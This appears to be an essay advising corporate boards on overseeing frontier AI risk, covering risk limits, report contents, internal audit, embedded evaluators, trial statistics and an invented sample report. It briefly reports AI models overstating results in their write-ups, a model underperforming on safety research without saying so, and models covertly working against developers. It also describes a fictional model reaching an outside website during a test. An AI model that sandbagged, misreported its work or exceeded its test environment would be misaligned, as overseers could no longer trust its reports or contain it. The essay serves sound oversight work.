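The board should decide how much risk it will accept before anyone knows the test results, because a limit chosen afterwards is likely to be one the model already meets. Campos and colleagues propose pairing each measure of danger with a measure of control. In their hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill requires a specified level of security, which is meant to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the company cannot reach the required level of control, it must halt development until it can.

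Campos and colleagues accept that nobody can yet reliably link test scores to probabilities, so the 1% in such a rule would be an expert's guess. Even a guess gives directors something to question and prevents managers from quietly relaxing the standard between models. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, as in aviation, where the American standard allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

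The definition of harm also affects which risks the board hears about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. SB 53 sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but directors who asked only about "severe" harm might not hear about a danger to 500 people. A board should use the lowest threshold in any law that applies to the company.

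### What the report should contain

Directors need the following information for each decision:

- **Test results.** Each result should appear beside the board's limit, with the number of attempts and the exact version of the model that staff tested.
- **Untested abilities.** Staff should list what they did not test and explain whether they lacked time, a suitable method or a reason to worry.
- **Safeguards.** The board needs evidence that each one works, including any recent failure.
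- **Dissent.** Staff who disagree with the recommendation should state their reasons in their own words.
- **Incidents.** Managers should include those too small for the law to require a report, and give the times at which managers and directors learned of them.

Untested abilities are the easiest thing to leave out of the report, because there are no results to prompt questions about them. Schuett suggests comparing the company's list of tests with those other developers run. Staff could also ask the people who built the model what they would test if they had another month.

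The report should fit on about a page, because directors already struggle with oversized board packs. Longer documents can support it, including what Campos and colleagues call a risk register. The register lists who is responsible for each risk, how serious the risk is before and after safeguards, which metrics staff track and what they plan to do next.

Campos and colleagues distinguish the senior manager who owns a risk from the chief risk officer, who runs the assessment process but does not make the decision. The chief risk officer's staff should therefore draft the report from the research teams' evidence. The risk's owner should write and separately sign the recommendation. The chief executive can add comments, but if the chief executive can edit the text, the board has no protection against omissions like those at Star.

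### Checking through internal audit

In 2023, Schuett proposed that AI developers set up internal audit teams, having found no sign that any of them had one. The chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust those assessments. The auditors could ask why staff skipped a test, attend the meetings where researchers interpret results, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Engineers could show them secret material without it leaving the company.

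Schuett also describes the drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers may find informal ways to influence the auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a developer would have to train auditors in AI, AI specialists in auditing, or both.

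*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things an internal audit team could examine: the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive and the results soon go out of date. Auditors can also check the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring. Governance reviews, which cover matters such as who may approve a release, are cheap and stay valid longer, but they can miss practical failures. In 2017 Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written policies and risk registers but left a known software flaw unpatched, and hackers exploited it.

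Access largely determines what auditors can conclude. If they see only policies and procedures, they can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. To judge whether it works, they need interviews, incident records and system logs, and sometimes access to the model itself. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can then stay with the company's own auditors.

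Timing is harder to solve. Companies typically audit their highest-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days. Even a quick special review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half that gap. Automated checks could run continuously on access logs and similar records, but someone would then have to audit the checks. It is therefore better for auditors to verify a report's evidence while staff are producing it than to start a full audit once the board has the draft.

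Whether a test measures the right thing is a scientific question, on which an internal team's opinion may carry less weight.

### Bringing in outside reviewers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section on the danger of models automating AI research. The second version reflected changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers received answers to more than two dozen questions, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report.

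Reviewers who work this way depend heavily on what the company tells them. Gomez and colleagues note that in an earlier review of Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by its models, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions. Directors should therefore ask for the reviewers' questions and the company's answers as well as the conclusion, because they may learn more from a vague answer to a precise question than from the conclusion itself.

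Having a company pay its own assessor creates another difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the firm that will assess it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. At American listed companies, the audit committee, not management, hires the auditors. A board's safety committee could hire its assessors in the same way, although the company would still pay them.

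### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors work inside a company and can see more than a reviewer who receives selected documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

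Altman promised similar "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September 2026. In November the company announced narrower agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
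| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months examining whether models work covertly against their developers | OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to; they can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI approves the staff; no publication of results on models used only inside the company |
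| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics object most to assessors' limited access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A board could give that job to internal auditors.

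Limits on publication matter less to directors, provided they receive the full findings. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can request redactions in the public report, but its Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version. Transluce can also take to the committee any dispute over access that OpenAI's managers do not resolve. Every assessor's contract should include both terms. Secrecy still hurts the board, because outside experts cannot correct mistakes in findings they never see.

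Assessors also need enough time. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

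### What "no failures in 300 trials" means

Accurate results can still mislead a board. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model to help with a weapon, and the safeguards stop every attempt. Managers might report "no failures in 300 trials", and a director might conclude that the safeguards never fail.

If the safeguards failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. After 300 successes, testers could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, ten million attempts would produce about 100,000 failures. If the rate were 0.1%, testers would see no failures in 300 trials about three times in four, but ten million attempts would still produce about 10,000.

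| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in ten million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

When no trials fail, the table approximates the highest likely failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials. One failure in 300 trials would raise that rate only from 1% to about 1.6%, so the difference between one failure and none is smaller than it looks.

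The shortcut works only if the trials are independent and resemble real attempts. If testers send each of 30 requests ten times, and the model nearly always treats the same request the same way, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials. The true rate could then be almost 10%. Attackers also look for a method that works and share it, so the rate may rise after release.

The figure of 100,000 can overstate the danger too. Most people who receive forbidden information could not build a weapon with it, and a second safeguard might catch many of the failures. If account monitoring caught 99% of dangerous requests and did not tend to miss the same ones as the first safeguard, 1,000 failures would remain. Directors therefore need to know how many dangerous requests the company expects, what a successful request would give the person making it, and whether the safeguards tend to miss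 the same requests.

### Tests that models outgrow and reports that AI writes

Testers also run out of tasks hard enough to show what a model cannot do. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

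At that pace, the newest models would handle tasks about 1.8 times as long after one quarter, so a board that meets every three months could be relying on an outdated picture. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. Staff should report "above what this test can measure" and give the date when a harder test will be ready.

AI-written reports can introduce errors. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI describes asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without reporting it.

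A developer that uses AI to run its tests, grade the answers and draft the summary could give its board a fluent report with the same kind of error at each stage. People should check a random sample of the AI's work, and the board should see how many mistakes they found. The sample has to include results that look reassuring, because staff will investigate alarming ones anyway.

### What should force a board vote

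Most reports will not require directors to vote. The committee can read them and leave the decision to managers. A vote should be compulsory in five situations:

- A result misses one of the board's limits, counting the highest likely figure and not the best estimate.
- Staff could not complete a test that the board had required, or the test gave no clear answer.
- A senior safety employee, the head of internal audit or an outside assessor objects in writing.
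- The company refused an assessor access that the assessor considered essential.
- An incident has occurred that the company must report to any government.

The training run, internal use or release should stop until the directors vote. Managers would need the board's agreement to continue and would gain nothing by sending the report late. The framework of Campos and colleagues is stricter, because it halts development until the company reaches the required level of control. A board that overrides its own limit should therefore record why.

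A formal vote also brings the decision within the business judgment rule. Some lawyers may still prefer directors to "note" a report rather than vote on it, because shareholders can more easily inspect papers connected with a board action.

### A sample report

The company, model and figures in this sample are invented.

| Item | Release of Model K: report to the safety committee, 2 March |
|---|---|
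| Decision | Managers want to release Model K on 16 March. The head of research owns the risk and recommends release. |
| Board's limit | Safeguards may fail on at most 0.1% of requests for help with a biological weapon, counting the highest likely rate. |
| Result | Safeguards failed twice in 3,000 attempts. The best estimate is 0.07% and the highest likely rate is 0.21%. Model K misses the limit, so the board must vote. |
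| Scale | Staff expect 200,000 such requests a year. About 130 would succeed at the best estimate and 420 at the highest likely rate. |
| Other abilities | Cyberattacks: within the limit. Automating AI research: no clear answer, because Model K completed nearly every task. |
| Not tested | Requests in languages other than English; use with laboratory software; the version that staff updated on 27 February. |
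| Safeguards | A filter blocks dangerous requests, and staff review suspicious accounts. Account monitoring failed for nine hours in February. |
| Incidents | Model K reached an outside website during a test on 11 February. Managers knew that day and the committee's chair knew the next morning. No law required a report. |
| Dissent | Two of the seven biology testers want four more weeks. Their memo and the head of research's reply follow in full. |
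| Checks | Internal auditors matched the totals to the original records. An outside assessor tested Model K but did not see its training data. The assessor's unredacted letter follows. |
| Use of AI | An AI model graded all 3,000 answers. Staff re-read a random 300 and found one failure that it had missed. The total of two includes this failure. |

The sample's main result could be badly wrong even if every statement in the sample is true. Staff re-read 300 answers and found one missed failure, so the 2,700 that nobody re-read may well contain about nine more. Together with the failures already found, that would make 11 in 3,000, a rate of 0.37%, and more than 700 successful requests a year. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single missed failure, but it is nearly four times the board's limit. A director can work it out without knowing any biology, and should ask for people to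 re-read the remaining answers before the vote.

She could also ask:

- Did anyone propose changing the 0.1% limit after the first results came in?
- Why did staff test a different version from the one the company will release, and what did the February update change?
- What do the two dissenting testers expect to find in four weeks? She should put this to them without the head of research in the room.
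- What could Model K do with laboratory software that it cannot do alone?
- Which harder test of AI research ability will give a clear answer, and when will it be ready?
- Did any suspicious accounts go unreviewed during the nine hours without monitoring?
- What did the assessor ask to see besides the training data, and who refused?
- How many other incidents did managers leave out, and who decided they were too minor?
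- What will the company do on 16 March if the board votes no?
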